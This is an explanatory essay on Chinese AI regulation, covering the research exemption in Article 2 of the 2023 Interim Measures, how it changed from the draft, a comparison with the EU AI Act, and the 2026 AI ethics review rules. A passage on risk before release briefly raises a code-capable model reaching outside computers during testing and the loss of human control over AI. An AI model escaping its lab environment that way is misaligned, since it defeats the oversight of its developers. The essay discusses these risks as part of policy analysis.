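# Research and in-house development of AI models under Chinese law: what the generative AI service rules exempt and what still applies

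## What the 2023 rules exempt and how the exemption was written

Generative artificial intelligence (generative AI) refers to models that produce text, images, audio, video and similar content. China's main rules on it are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (the Interim Measures), in force since 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's lead regulator of the internet, data and generative AI services, issued them with six other government bodies. The rules place duties on anyone who offers chatbots, image generators and similar tools to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. This research exemption covers much of the work in university laboratories, and in AI companies before a product launches.

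People disagree about how much freedom the exemption gives and whether it gives too much. Some think research should stay exempt until it becomes a public service. Others point out that data law, personal information law and ethics review already apply to it. Others worry that in practice nobody supervises frontier training, the training of general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Part of the disagreement depends on the exact wording of the 2023 text.

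### The text of Article 2

Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) has three paragraphs. The first applies the rules to the use of generative AI technology to provide the mainland public with services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content. Article 22 defines providers broadly, including individuals and companies that only offer a programming interface (an API) through which other people's software sends requests to the model.

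The second paragraph deals with news publishing, film and television production, and artistic creation, where any separate state rules take priority. The third paragraph, the research exemption, lists industry associations, companies, educational and research institutions, public cultural bodies and relevant professional bodies, and ends with "etc." (等). The Interim Measures do not apply where such an organization researches, develops or applies generative AI technology and has not provided generative AI services to the mainland public. AGORA's unofficial English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), gives the exempt acts as "research, develop, and use".

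The exemption depends almost entirely on its final condition, that the organisation has not served the mainland public. The list of bodies does little to narrow it. The same list appears word for word in Article 5, which names the organisations whose cooperation on innovation, data resources and risk prevention the state supports, and it looks like a stock phrase for the whole AI sector. The list omits individuals, but someone who trains a small model at home and shows it to nobody falls outside the first paragraph anyway, because they provide no service to the public.

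The exemption sets no limit on a model's size, computing power or capabilities. The work does not have to be academic or non-commercial, and the organisation does not have to notify anyone that it is relying on the exemption. Since the condition mentions only the public in mainland China, it also seems to exempt a Chinese developer whose only users are abroad.

It is less clear whether a company keeps the exemption for its internal work once it launches a public chatbot. The third paragraph describes organisations that have not provided public services, so a strict reader could conclude that a single launch ends the exemption for all of the company's work. That reading fits badly with the first paragraph, which applies the rules to services and not to companies, and with the official press briefing, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, which describes the rules as governing generative AI services. The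 more natural reading is that the company is a provider for its public chatbot and remains exempt for a separate model that only its own researchers can reach, although no article spells this out.

### From the April draft to the July text

The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. Its leadership approved the final version on 23 May, only thirteen days after comments closed, and the seven bodies promulgated it on 10 July. Cai (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, set the two versions side by side. For Article 2 the differences come to this:

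| Element | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Acts that bring the rules into play | Researching, developing or using generative AI products, and serving the public | Using generative AI technology to serve the public |
| Kind of service | "Services", with no further description | Services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content |
| Audience | The public in mainland China | The public in mainland China |
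| Content named in the definitions | Text, images, sound, video, code | Text, images, audio, video |
| Organisations that do not serve the public | No mention | Expressly exempt |

Both lists of content are open-ended, so removing "code" probably changes little. The first and last rows matter more, and English-language accounts have often got the first one wrong.

DigiChina's translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), makes the draft rules appear to cover research on its own. It says they apply to the research, development and use of generative AI products, "and to the provision of services to the public". This gives the rules two separate triggers, and a laboratory that never served anyone would meet the first. But the Chinese sentence has no "and to". It has one phrase about researching, developing or using products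 and another about providing services to the mainland public, followed by a single particle (的), which in Chinese legal drafting closes the description of the case a rule covers. Because the particle appears only once, after both phrases, the natural reading is that they describe one case, in which somebody develops or uses a generative AI product and serves the public with it. Sun and Zeng (2023) made the same point in *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation* while the draft was still under review, calling the circulating translation misleading and treating service to the public as a cumulative requirement.

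The rest of the draft supports them. Article 5 defined providers as those who use generative AI products to offer services such as chat or image generation, and the later duties fell on these providers. Helen Toner, one of the draft's translators and then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, discussed the issue in DigiChina's forum of expert reactions, *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* Toner wrote that it would be ambitious and unusual to hold researchers to such standards, and that every article after the scope clause seemed to leave research out. Toner called this a seeming contradiction and wondered what had led to it. The grammar of the Chinese text resolves most of the contradiction. In the same forum, two lawyers from the firm Covington & Burling took the scope to be services provided to the public and did not mention a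 separate rule for research.

The other reading persists in *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop at Google. It says the draft would have covered all uses of generative AI, including research, and ranks the narrower scope as the most significant change in the final text. This overstates the change but has some basis, because the draft did contain duties about the development stage, for example on training data and the people who label it. A commentary in China Daily (2023) listed research and development and training among the activities on which the draft placed obligations. *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (川島, 2025), a study by a legal scholar at Kobe University, describes the draft as reaching from development through to the provision of services. These descriptions are right about the stages of work the draft covered when a developer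 was preparing a public launch, but they do not show that the draft bound a laboratory with no public service. Articles 7 and 8 of the final text also keep duties of this kind for providers.

The draft included research and development (研发) in the clause that brought people under the rules, so a cautious reader might have worried that the rules covered research and development itself. The final text removes the term from that clause and puts it in the new paragraph's exemption.

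The draft did not make clear whether it covered a service licensed to one private company for in-house use, a question Sun and Zeng had raised. The exemption now covers organisations that "apply" the technology as well as those that develop it, so a company whose own staff use a model is outside the rules. The rules may cover its supplier, because lawyers still dispute whether business customers count as "the public", as 陈 (2023) explains in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》的五大要点解读*.

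The exemption also makes it harder to argue that other articles apply to research. Article 4, for instance, calls for measures against discrimination during algorithm design and the selection of training data, and Article 8 covers data labelling "in the course of researching and developing" the technology. Without the exemption, an official would have had only a weak argument for applying these articles to a closed laboratory, and the exemption leaves almost none.

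Commentators describe the size of the change differently. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* calls it an explicit clarification, while 川島 writes that the paragraph both limits the scope and makes it clearer. *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, by Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, presents it as a real exclusion that the drafters added after public comments and that greatly lightens the burden at the development stage. "Clarification" seems the better word for pure research, because the draft had already tied development to serving the public. The lawyers' view is stronger for in-house use, since the draft had left companies in real doubt.

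The change was part of a broader shift between the April draft and the July rules. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other agencies joined it in issuing the July rules, several of them responsible for science, education or industry. The drafters also added the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress to the rules' statutory basis. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) links the narrower scope to an expectation that organisations would adopt generative AI widely, which rules written for public chatbots would only slow down.

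### What an organisation may do without filing

An organisation that keeps a model away from the mainland public can develop it and use it internally without registering anything under the Interim Measures. It can pre-train the model (teach it general patterns from a very large body of data) and fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples). It can test the model for as long as it likes, including for dangerous abilities, and these rules don't require it to report the results to the CAC. It can also give the model to its own employees for writing, coding, analysis or further AI research. Christodorescu and colleagues mention healthcare, public administration and industrial automation as settings where non-public systems are exempt.

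The exemption frees laboratories from substantive duties as well as paperwork. Providers of public services have to keep illegal content out of what their models generate, sign agreements with registered users and run a channel for complaints. Under Article 19, they also have to cooperate with inspections by giving technical support and, if asked, explaining where their training data came from, how much there is, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works. An exempt laboratory has none of these duties under the Interim Measures, so the CAC cannot use Article 19 to inspect it.

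When people talk about the exemption, they usually mean exemption from filing and the security assessment. 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, call these the core regulatory requirements for generative AI products. Article 17 imposes them only on public services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The April draft had required them of every public generative AI service, so the final text is narrower here too.

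Filing (备案) means registering an algorithm or a service with the authorities. Sheehan explains in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that Chinese agencies have long kept such registers, for things such as building projects and published books, and that a filing is normally a record and explicitly not a licence. The CAC's register of algorithms grew out of earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, the systems that choose what people see in a feed. Those rules asked for fairly basic information, such as the algorithm's name and type, the form of the service and a self-assessment report. But in 2023 regulators began to withhold acceptance of a generative AI filing until they were satisfied that the model was safe, which made filing work much more like a licence.

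A security assessment evaluates the service itself. It goes back to 2018 CAC provisions on blogs, chat services and other online platforms with influence over public opinion. According to 川島, these provisions were meant to address the spread of harmful information and the risk that a platform's power to mobilise people could get out of control. This origin helps explain the exemption's limits, since a model that only forty engineers can use has no mass audience to mobilise, though it may pose other risks.

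Companies offering AI services to the public were affected even before the Interim Measures took effect. On 31 July 2023 a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services. 解 and 赵 quote the store's explanation to developers that the apps lacked the permits they needed to operate in China. In that notice, the store relied on the older rules for "deep synthesis", a Chinese legal term for AI-generated media.

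### The regulators

The CAC is the most important of the seven bodies for generative AI. 川島 describes it as the government side of a Communist Party apparatus whose main job is managing online public opinion. It issued the 2023 rules with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the Ministries of Education, Public Security, and Science and Technology, the National Radio and Television Administration, and the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning. Under Article 16, each of these bodies, along with the press and publication authorities, manages generative AI services within its existing remit.

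For research, the other ministries may matter as much as the CAC. Sun and Zeng noted in 2023 that bodies such as the Ministry of Science and Technology and MIIT were responsible for promoting AI. MIIT now also leads on AI ethics review, which can apply to a project long before anyone plans a launch. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC's guidance and writes most of the country's AI safety standards.

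### Why the exemption stops at the Interim Measures

Chinese rules come in ranks, and the rank of a rule decides what it can override.

| Rank | Who makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law (statute) | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Data Security Law; Personal Information Protection Law |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council, China's cabinet | Regulations on Network Data Security Management |
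| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies, alone or jointly | The Interim Measures |
| National standard | The standardisation authorities, with committees such as TC260 drafting | Basic security requirements for generative AI services |
| Guidance | Ministries, committees and expert bodies | Codes of AI ethics |

The Legislation Law, which governs how Chinese bodies make rules, ranks laws above administrative regulations and both above departmental rules. Standards and guidance rank below all three. Law.asia's *Shape of China’s AI regulations and prospects* describes the standards as a way of implementing the laws and regulations. Many standards are formally only recommendations, but a regulator can give one practical force by using it to judge a filing.

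The Interim Measures are a departmental rule, so the CAC and its partners can decide whom the rule binds but cannot release anyone from a duty that the legislature has imposed. The third paragraph of Article 2 waives only "the provisions of these Measures" and mentions no other law. A university that trains a model on hospital records has nothing to file under the Interim Measures, but the Personal Information Protection Law still applies to those records.

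Other articles also tie the Interim Measures to higher-ranking laws. Article 1 names four statutes as their basis. Under Article 21, a provider who breaks the rules is penalized under those statutes first, and the departments use their own powers only where the statutes have no applicable provision. The draft would have added a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Library of Congress' *China* notes that the final text dropped this fine. The departments can still issue warnings, public criticism and orders to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service. The heavier penalties are therefore in the statutes, which apply according to their own scope, whether or not a model is released to the public.

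The 2023 rules rely on general statutes because China has lacked a dedicated AI statute. Two Han Kun lawyers, 贾 and 龙 (2026), noted this gap in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, their review of a December 2025 CAC draft on AI companions and other services that imitate human personality. That draft rests on a similar list of existing laws and administrative regulations. Its scope clause also follows the 2023 pattern, covering products and services for the public in mainland China.

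## The case for leaving research free until it reaches the public

Supporters of the research exemption think the Interim Measures should apply only once someone offers a generative AI service to the public. They argue that the harms in question begin at that point, that earlier duties would mostly burden people who cause no harm, and that rules for unfinished technology quickly go out of date. Some add that falling behind in AI would itself make China less secure.

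### Harms that need an audience

The Interim Measures deal mainly with illegal content, the deception of users and the mobilisation of public opinion, all of which need an audience. If an experimental model invents a story about a failing bank and three engineers read it, they correct the model. The same story in a popular app could lead thousands of people to withdraw their savings.

The official press briefing on the rules gives a longer list of problems: false information, violations of personal information rights, threats to data security, and bias and discrimination. This list only partly supports leaving research free until it reaches the public. False information does harm only once people see it, but a laboratory can misuse personal data or leak a dataset before it has any users.

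In a 2025 history of Chinese AI policy, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, offers a possible reason why regulators have eased slightly on public chatbots. A chatbot gives each user a separate answer, while a social media post can reach millions of people, so an occasional forbidden answer about Taiwan or Tiananmen threatens the party's control of opinion much less than a viral post does. If this is right, a model with no public users should worry regulators even less, at least where opinion is concerned.

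The argument doesn't explain the whole exemption, though. A Chinese developer whose only users are abroad also seems to fall outside the rules, even though its model can deceive them as easily as it can deceive people in China. The boundary makes more sense as a way to protect domestic public opinion than as a general rule about when AI becomes harmful.

### The cost of filing every experiment

Research produces many more models than products. Developers filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment. One large research group could train as many experimental models as that in a year and discard most of them. If each needed a filing, the regulator would either fall far behind or start approving them with little review. A big technology company could hire staff for the paperwork, but a university group or a start-up would have to take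 time away from its research.

Lawyers who advise businesses welcomed the July text. Duan and colleagues thought the exemption would reduce the burden on developers and reassure companies that wanted generative AI for internal purposes, such as making their staff more efficient. They give no figure for the savings, and they were writing for clients who stood to gain from lighter rules. Cai, of the law firm Zhong Lun, found the duties in the final text more restrained.

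The China Project identifies a more specific cost in the April draft, which would have given providers three months to retrain a model after it produced unlawful content. Developers would have had to pay for extra training outside their normal schedule, including for older models they still supported. This would have been especially hard on open-source developers, so they might have published fewer models. This is good evidence that badly designed duties can discourage development, but the deadline applied to providers, and the final text dropped it even for them.

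*Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (Pi, 2024) treats the exemption as a sign of China's commitment to AI research. Pi worries that the rules give the same duties to every "provider", including a small company that builds an app on somebody else's model and can't see that model's training data. Pi proposes giving the original developers clearer duties of their own, which might include releasing a model in stages, first to security researchers and a few other selected users. Someone can therefore support the exemption for ordinary research and still want more duties for the companies that train the largest models.

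### Rules for an unfinished technology

One set of Chinese AI rules had already become outdated quickly. The CAC and two ministries adopted their rules on "deep synthesis" in November 2022, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 川島's view, the technology had by then moved beyond what those rules could handle. By April 2023 the CAC had drafted another set.

That draft required generated content to be true and accurate, and it made providers guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. 川島 points out that, read strictly, it would have barred providers from launching any model that ever made up a fact, which would have ruled out every large language model of the time.

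About two weeks after the draft came out, critics raised this at a conference at Renmin University in Beijing. Wu Mengyi, a vice-president of the search company Baidu, argued that the accuracy requirement conflicted with how generative AI works, and that regulators should concentrate on unlawful uses while the technology was new. Cheng Ying, a senior engineer at a research institute under MIIT, also objected to blanket demands for truthful data and output. Under the July text, providers need only take effective measures to improve accuracy.

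The episode shows how easily regulators can misjudge a new technology. It is weaker evidence that early rules entrench mistakes, because the CAC corrected this one within about three months. The criticism also concerned a technical standard that no developer could meet. A duty to keep a model secure, or to tell a ministry that a very large training run had begun, would depend much less on how the technology developed.

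### Why the government loosened the rules in 2023

Article 3 of the Interim Measures commits the state to weighing development and security equally. Some Chinese scholars treated development as part of security. The prominent civil law scholar Wang Liming argued in 2023 that the greatest danger for China was falling behind technologically. Zhang Linghan, a leading scholar of AI law, titled an analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", a phrase the Carnegie Endowment describes as common in party circles. Officials put it more mildly. China Daily (2023) reported in August that Sui Jing, who headed MIIT's cybersecurity administration, called innovation "the fundamental driving force".

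川島 traces how this view gained ground between the April draft and the July text. On 28 April 2023, seventeen days after the draft appeared, the Politburo, the party's senior leadership body, called for attention to general-purpose AI, to an "ecosystem" for innovation and to preventing risk. 川島 notes that this sentence puts development and innovation before risk, and thinks the drafters probably changed course in response. The official press briefing supports this, since it quotes the same sentence under its first reason for issuing the rules.

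The rest of the explanation is more speculative. 川島 infers that AI developers and other ministries objected strongly to a draft that the CAC had written alone, and that supporters of AI development inside the party and government then pushed back. The six extra signatories and the softer duties fit this account, as does the Carnegie Endowment's report that scholars held roundtables on the draft and proposed specific changes while Baidu and other large companies lobbied quietly. But the ministries bargained in private, and 川島 puts a question mark in the title of the diagram of the rival camps. The suggestion that the army may have sided with the innovators because of AI's military uses is even more speculative.

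川島 regards the July text as a balance between competing interests at one moment rather than a victory for deregulation, since the CAC kept its security assessments, its content rules and a say over providers' training data. 川島 sees the same pattern in competition law, where China cracked down on internet platforms in 2021 and relented from spring 2022 as the economy weakened. 川島 warns that the balance on AI could also shift quickly if leaders came to see the technology as a threat to the regime's stability.

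The Carnegie Endowment puts more weight on the economy. In its account, the party tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak and needs growth. In late 2022 it had reason to feel weak, because ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind and new American export controls threatened their supply of advanced chips. Economic growth fell to 3.1 percent that year, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning body, gained influence over AI policy and was the second signatory of the July rules, after the CAC.

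This helps explain the timing, but it covers only a few swings in policy over eight years, and it concerns the softening of the rules as a whole more than the exemption. It also gives supporters of the exemption reason to worry that, if leaders loosened the rules because China was behind, they might tighten them once it caught up. Carnegie found early signs of tightening in 2025, after DeepSeek released a model that matched the best American ones. Provincial authorities reportedly screened DeepSeek's investors, some of its employees reportedly handed in their passports, and regulators adopted new rules on labelling AI-generated content. But the economy was still weak, and venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of that year.

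None of those measures changed the exemption, and the December 2025 draft that 贾 and 龙 reviewed kept the same boundary. By then, Chinese regulators had continued to regulate at the point of public service through at least one change in the political mood.

*A Red Flag*, a note published by the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argues that the 2023 Interim Measures were a cautious decision to slow down generative AI in China, mainly for domestic political reasons, rather than a loosening. That is hard to reconcile with the exemption and the changes made after April. The argument is more plausible for public chatbots, and delaying those could still hold back research indirectly, because companies fund much of their research from product revenue.

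### The European Union's research exclusions

The EU's AI Act, which the Council of the EU adopted in May 2024, also exempts research, but in two separate provisions.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This exclusion can last as long as the research does, but ends if the system acquires another purpose. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of any AI system or model, including commercial ones, before it goes on the market or into service. This second exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and researchers must still follow other EU law.

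川島 treats the EU and Chinese rules as alike on this point, since neither applies to development before a product reaches the market. That is right while a model is still being developed, but the rules differ once an organisation starts using the model for its own work, because the EU AI Act defines "putting into service" to include a developer's own use.

| Situation | China's Interim Measures | EU AI Act |
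|---|---|---|
| Training and laboratory testing | Exempt | Excluded by Article 2(8) |
| A model used for years, only for scientific research | Exempt | Excluded by Article 2(6) |
| A company's own model that assesses its job applicants | Exempt, because the public receives no service | Covered, normally as a high-risk use |
| A trial in real-world conditions | Exempt unless it amounts to a service to the mainland public | Outside the Article 2(8) exclusion |
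| Sale to a single business customer | Disputed | Covered |

The job applicants show why the boundaries differ. According to 川島, the EU classifies AI mainly by the risk to people's rights, while China gives more weight to the manipulation of opinion and the stability of the regime. A hiring model can discriminate against applicants who never see its output, which is a reason to cover it in a law based on rights, but much less of a reason to cover it in a law about public opinion.

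For general-purpose models the gap is narrower. The EU Act's recitals, which explain how to read its articles, say that a developer's duties for such a model do not apply to purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10²⁵ training operations, so this duty can arise before training ends. The Interim Measures have no equivalent.

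The comparison therefore supports only part of the Chinese exemption. European lawmakers agreed that research should be left free before release, but not that a company's permanent use of its own system is research, or that such use should escape regulation because the public has no access.

### Whether risk begins at release

Critics of the exemption object that a capable model can do harm while its developer is still training it, testing it or using it in-house. A thief who copies its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, gets a model whose safeguards are easy to remove. A model that can write and run code could reach computers outside the laboratory during a test. Employees could use it for fraud or hacking, and managers could rely on it for decisions about workers or patients. These risks grow with the model's abilities, which the exemption does not limit.

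Chinese leaders and experts have begun to discuss dangers that AI could pose even without public users. The Carnegie Endowment reports that senior academics with close links to the government have called for action on catastrophic risks, including the loss of human control over AI. In 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges. The 2023 argument about illegal content and public opinion barely applies to such risks.

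Supporters of the exemption reply that other laws cover harm before release. A laboratory still has to obey the statutes on personal information and data security, and the Criminal Law punishes people who break into computer systems, with or without AI. 川島 adds that a national expert committee's 2021 ethics code for AI applies to exempt developers too. Under the code, which is only guidance, they should make their systems more controllable and easier to audit, and strengthen ethics review when they collect data and develop algorithms.

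This reply is convincing where the law already recognises a victim, such as a patient whose records leak or a company whose server an employee attacks. It is less convincing for dangers that come from the model's own abilities, since imprisoning a thief doesn't recover stolen weights. Supporters could accept this and keep their main point about cost. A duty to protect the most capable models, or to report only the largest training runs, would leave nearly all university groups and start-ups as free as they are now.

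## The case that existing law covers research: ethics review

People who think Chinese law already supervises AI research can point first to ethics review, in which a committee decides, normally before a project starts, whether its benefits justify its risks. Hospitals have long reviewed experiments on patients this way. The Chinese government extended the practice to AI research in 2023 and issued separate ethics rules for AI in 2026. Neither set of rules has an exemption like the one for research in the Interim Measures, so a laboratory with nothing to file under those Measures may still need a committee's approval before it trains a model. Whether it does depends a good deal on what the laboratory itself decides.

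### The general rules of 2023

Ethics review is based on the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, as amended in 2021. The law makes universities, research institutes and companies responsible for reviewing the ethics of their own work and bans research that violates scientific ethics. It leaves the procedure to other rules. *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (顾, 尤 and colleagues, 2023) described the law and related policy documents as broad guidance with little that an organisation could put into practice.

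The trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (the 2023 Ethics Measures) supplied the procedure for ethics review. They took effect on 1 December 2023 and apply to every scientific field. The Ministry of Science and Technology issued them with nine other bodies. The official notice, *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), lists MIIT, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission among the nine.

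Article 2 of the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), available in English from AGORA, covers research on people, including research that uses personal information, and research on laboratory animals. It also covers other work that may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Much AI research falls under this last category, if it is covered at all.

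The 2023 rules also require a committee to have at least seven members, some from outside the organisation, and two-thirds of those present to agree on a decision. For seven kinds of research with especially serious risks, government experts must review the project again after the committee has approved it. Four of the seven are biomedical, such as research that alters the genes of human embryos. The other three became the entire AI list in 2026.

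### Which AI projects the 2026 rules cover

MIIT and nine other departments issued the trial Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (the 2026 AI Ethics Measures), dated 20 March 2026. MIIT announced them in early April, and they took effect at once. Zhu (2026), in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, called them the country's first dedicated rules of this kind. The 2023 Ethics Measures still apply on matters they do not cover.

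Article 2 covers AI research, technological development and other activities in mainland China that "may pose" ethical risks. It names risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment and sustainable development. This definition applies whether or not a model has users, and wherever those users are. A Chinese developer that serves only foreign customers seems to fall outside the Interim Measures, but if its engineers work in mainland China, the ethics rules can still apply to their work.

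The article sets no threshold for a model's size or abilities. It requires review if the work "may pose" an ethical risk, which is a low bar, but the organisation doing the work decides whether its project meets it. A student project on hiring software could therefore need review, while a company could decide that a very large language model poses no ethical risk.

Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the organisation, is harder to classify. The Interim Measures expressly exempt organisations that "apply" generative AI without serving the public, whereas Article 2 of the 2026 rules names research and development, followed by "other activities". An engineer who retrains the company's model is clearly doing development. An accountant who uses the finished model to draft letters probably isn't, and a manager who uses it to rank job applicants falls somewhere in between.

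### Who must have an ethics committee

The 2026 rules set a narrower requirement for ethics committees than the one described in the introduction to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a newsletter article with a full translation of the rules. The introduction says that every university, research institution and company developing AI must set up a committee.

Article 9 requires organisations engaged in AI activities to establish committees in line with Article 4 of the 2023 Ethics Measures. Article 4 makes a committee compulsory only if an organisation works in a field such as life sciences, medicine or AI and its research touches an ethically sensitive area (科技伦理敏感领域). In the Chinese text, this last condition comes after the list of fields and applies to all of them. Other organisations that need ethics reviews may choose to set up a committee.

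Article 9 probably does not require every organisation working in AI to have a committee, though a stricter reader could argue that it creates a new duty for everyone in AI and refers to Article 4 only for the details. Article 4 is mostly about who needs a committee, so there would be little reason to refer to it if everyone needed one. Article 12 of the 2026 rules also explains what happens when an organisation has no committee, which would be odd if every organisation had to have one.

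Neither text defines "sensitive area", though Article 52 of the 2023 rules defines other terms, including "ethical risk" and "minimal risk". A company that trains models on medical records would struggle to argue that its work is not sensitive, while one that trains a general-purpose language model on web text could argue this more easily.

An organisation without a committee must commission a review from a service centre if its project falls within Article 2. Service centres are specialised bodies that local or central authorities can set up at existing institutions and then supervise. A company that decides it needs no committee may therefore have a more independent reviewer than a company that has one.

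### From application to decision

The project leader applies to the committee or service centre, and the application has three parts. The first is a plan covering the project's aims, staff and funding, how the algorithm will work, where the data comes from, how the team will test the system, and who is likely to use it. The second is an assessment of the ethical risks, with plans for monitoring them and for emergencies. The third is a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity. A regulator that received this application for a frontier model would learn a good deal, but the rules do not require the applicant to state how much computing power the training will use or how the developer will protect the finished weights from theft.

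Article 15 gives reviewers six criteria, including human well-being, fairness and controllability. For human well-being, they ask whether the project has scientific and social value and whether its benefits justify its risks. For fairness, they look at the choice of training data and the steps the team has taken against bias and "algorithmic exploitation", a phrase Geopolitechs connects with the treatment of drivers and couriers on ride-hailing and delivery platforms. For controllability, they check whether the system can handle extreme situations, whether users can intervene in its basic operation, and whether the team has plans for monitoring and emergencies.

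The other three criteria are transparency, accountability and privacy. For transparency, reviewers look at what the team discloses about a system's purpose, logic and risks, and whether the team uses technical methods to make the system easier to explain. Accountability mostly means keeping logs good enough to trace a problem to its source, but it also includes staff qualifications. Privacy covers the collection, storage and use of personal data.

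The reviewers have 30 days from accepting an application to approve it, return it for changes and further review, or refuse it. They can take longer over a complicated case. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal to the same committee or service centre, which makes a new decision within seven working days if it finds the grounds sufficient.

After approval, the project leader must report changes in the risks. The committee or service centre checks the project again, generally at least once every 12 months, and can suspend or stop the work. Organisations that share a project can accept each other's reviews, so a company could rely on the decision of a partner university.

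The procedure varies with the risk and the urgency:

| Procedure | When it applies | Who reviews | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Most projects | At least five committee members, at a meeting | 30 days |
| Simplified | Risks no greater than those of daily life, small changes to an approved plan, or follow-up of a project without major changes | At least two members, whom the chair chooses | 30 days |
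| Emergency | Public emergencies and similar situations | The committee or service centre, with outside advisers if needed | 72 hours |
| Expert re-examination | Projects on the official list, after a first approval | A panel that a provincial or central department organises | A further 30 days |

A simplified review must move to the general procedure if a reviewer objects, has doubts or disagrees with a colleague. The 2023 rules also forbid using an emergency as an excuse to avoid a review or lower its standards.

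An organisation must register a new ethics committee within 30 days on a national platform run by the Ministry of Science and Technology, and report on the committee's work by 31 March each year. It must register individual projects only if they are on the list for expert re-examination. It must do so within 30 days of approval and then report on those projects every year. The government does not automatically receive the files for other projects.

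### Expert re-examination and its waiver

Expert re-examination is the part of the system in which people whom the organisation did not choose look at the project. The 2026 list contains three kinds of development work:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithmic models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness
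- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or personal health

All three were already on the 2023 list in almost the same words. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) quotes Wei Yiming, an industry and information technology expert, who called the 2026 rules an important extension of the country's ethics framework. That description fits the procedure, but the range of AI projects that government experts must review did not grow.

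The organisation applies for re-examination once its own committee or service centre has given a first approval. Companies owned by the central government, and universities and institutes directly under central bodies, apply to the ministry or other central department responsible for them. All other organisations, including private AI companies, apply to the provincial authorities. The authority handling the application forms a panel of at least five experts, and two-thirds of them must support the panel's opinion. Members of the committee that approved the project cannot take part.

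The panel examines whether the first review was lawful and reasonable. It starts from the file the organisation has put together and may question the researchers, but it does not have to redo the review. The committee or service centre then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. Follow-up checks take place at least every six months instead of every twelve.

Under Article 26, an organisation may skip the second review, expert re-examination, if its AI activity is already subject to registration, filing or approval under the rules on deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms or generative AI services, and that process includes compliance with ethical requirements. *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), an explanation of the rules by MIIT's science and technology department, presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

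The waiver is unavailable to a listed project that never goes through filing or a similar process. Oddly, this means the research exemption leads to closer supervision in this one respect. A company building a listed model for a public chatbot can use its filing to avoid the expert panel, while a company building the same model for its own staff has no filing to use and needs the panel's approval.

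Article 26 does not specify whether a company that plans to launch a product later can skip the panel at the start because it expects to file. The ethics review should come before the work starts, but filing normally comes when a service is nearly ready. If the company can skip the panel, no government expert needs to see the project until after the training.

Geopolitechs also says that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but no article in its translation creates that duty. Article 26 lets a filing replace the second ethics review but does not make the first review a condition of filing.

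### A language model for internal use

A private company in Shenzhen might plan to train a large general-purpose language model for its own engineers to use in writing code and running experiments. It would have nothing to file with the CAC because it would not offer the model to anyone else.

The project leader first assesses whether the work may pose an ethical risk, using a method that the company's own committee writes under Article 9 of the 2023 rules. The leader has good reasons to answer yes, since the training data will almost certainly contain personal information and the 2023 rules mention research that uses it. But that mention is in a clause about human research participants, and the company could reply that people whose old forum posts it has copied are not participants. If the leader concludes that the project poses no ethical risk, nobody applies for a review, and the rules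 do not require the company to report that conclusion to the government.

If the leader decides that there is a risk, the company needs a reviewer. It must have a committee if it regards general-purpose models as ethically sensitive; otherwise, it can leave the review to a service centre. A large company will probably set up a committee anyway, since that keeps its plans in-house and lets it choose most of the reviewers.

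The leader then writes the application. The company has to describe the data, the algorithm and its testing methods, but it decides which tests to run. It could test whether the model helps with cyberattacks, or it could test only coding accuracy and bias, and either choice would fill in the required part of the form. A good committee would notice that testing only accuracy and bias was incomplete, but the six criteria do not require it to ask for any particular test.

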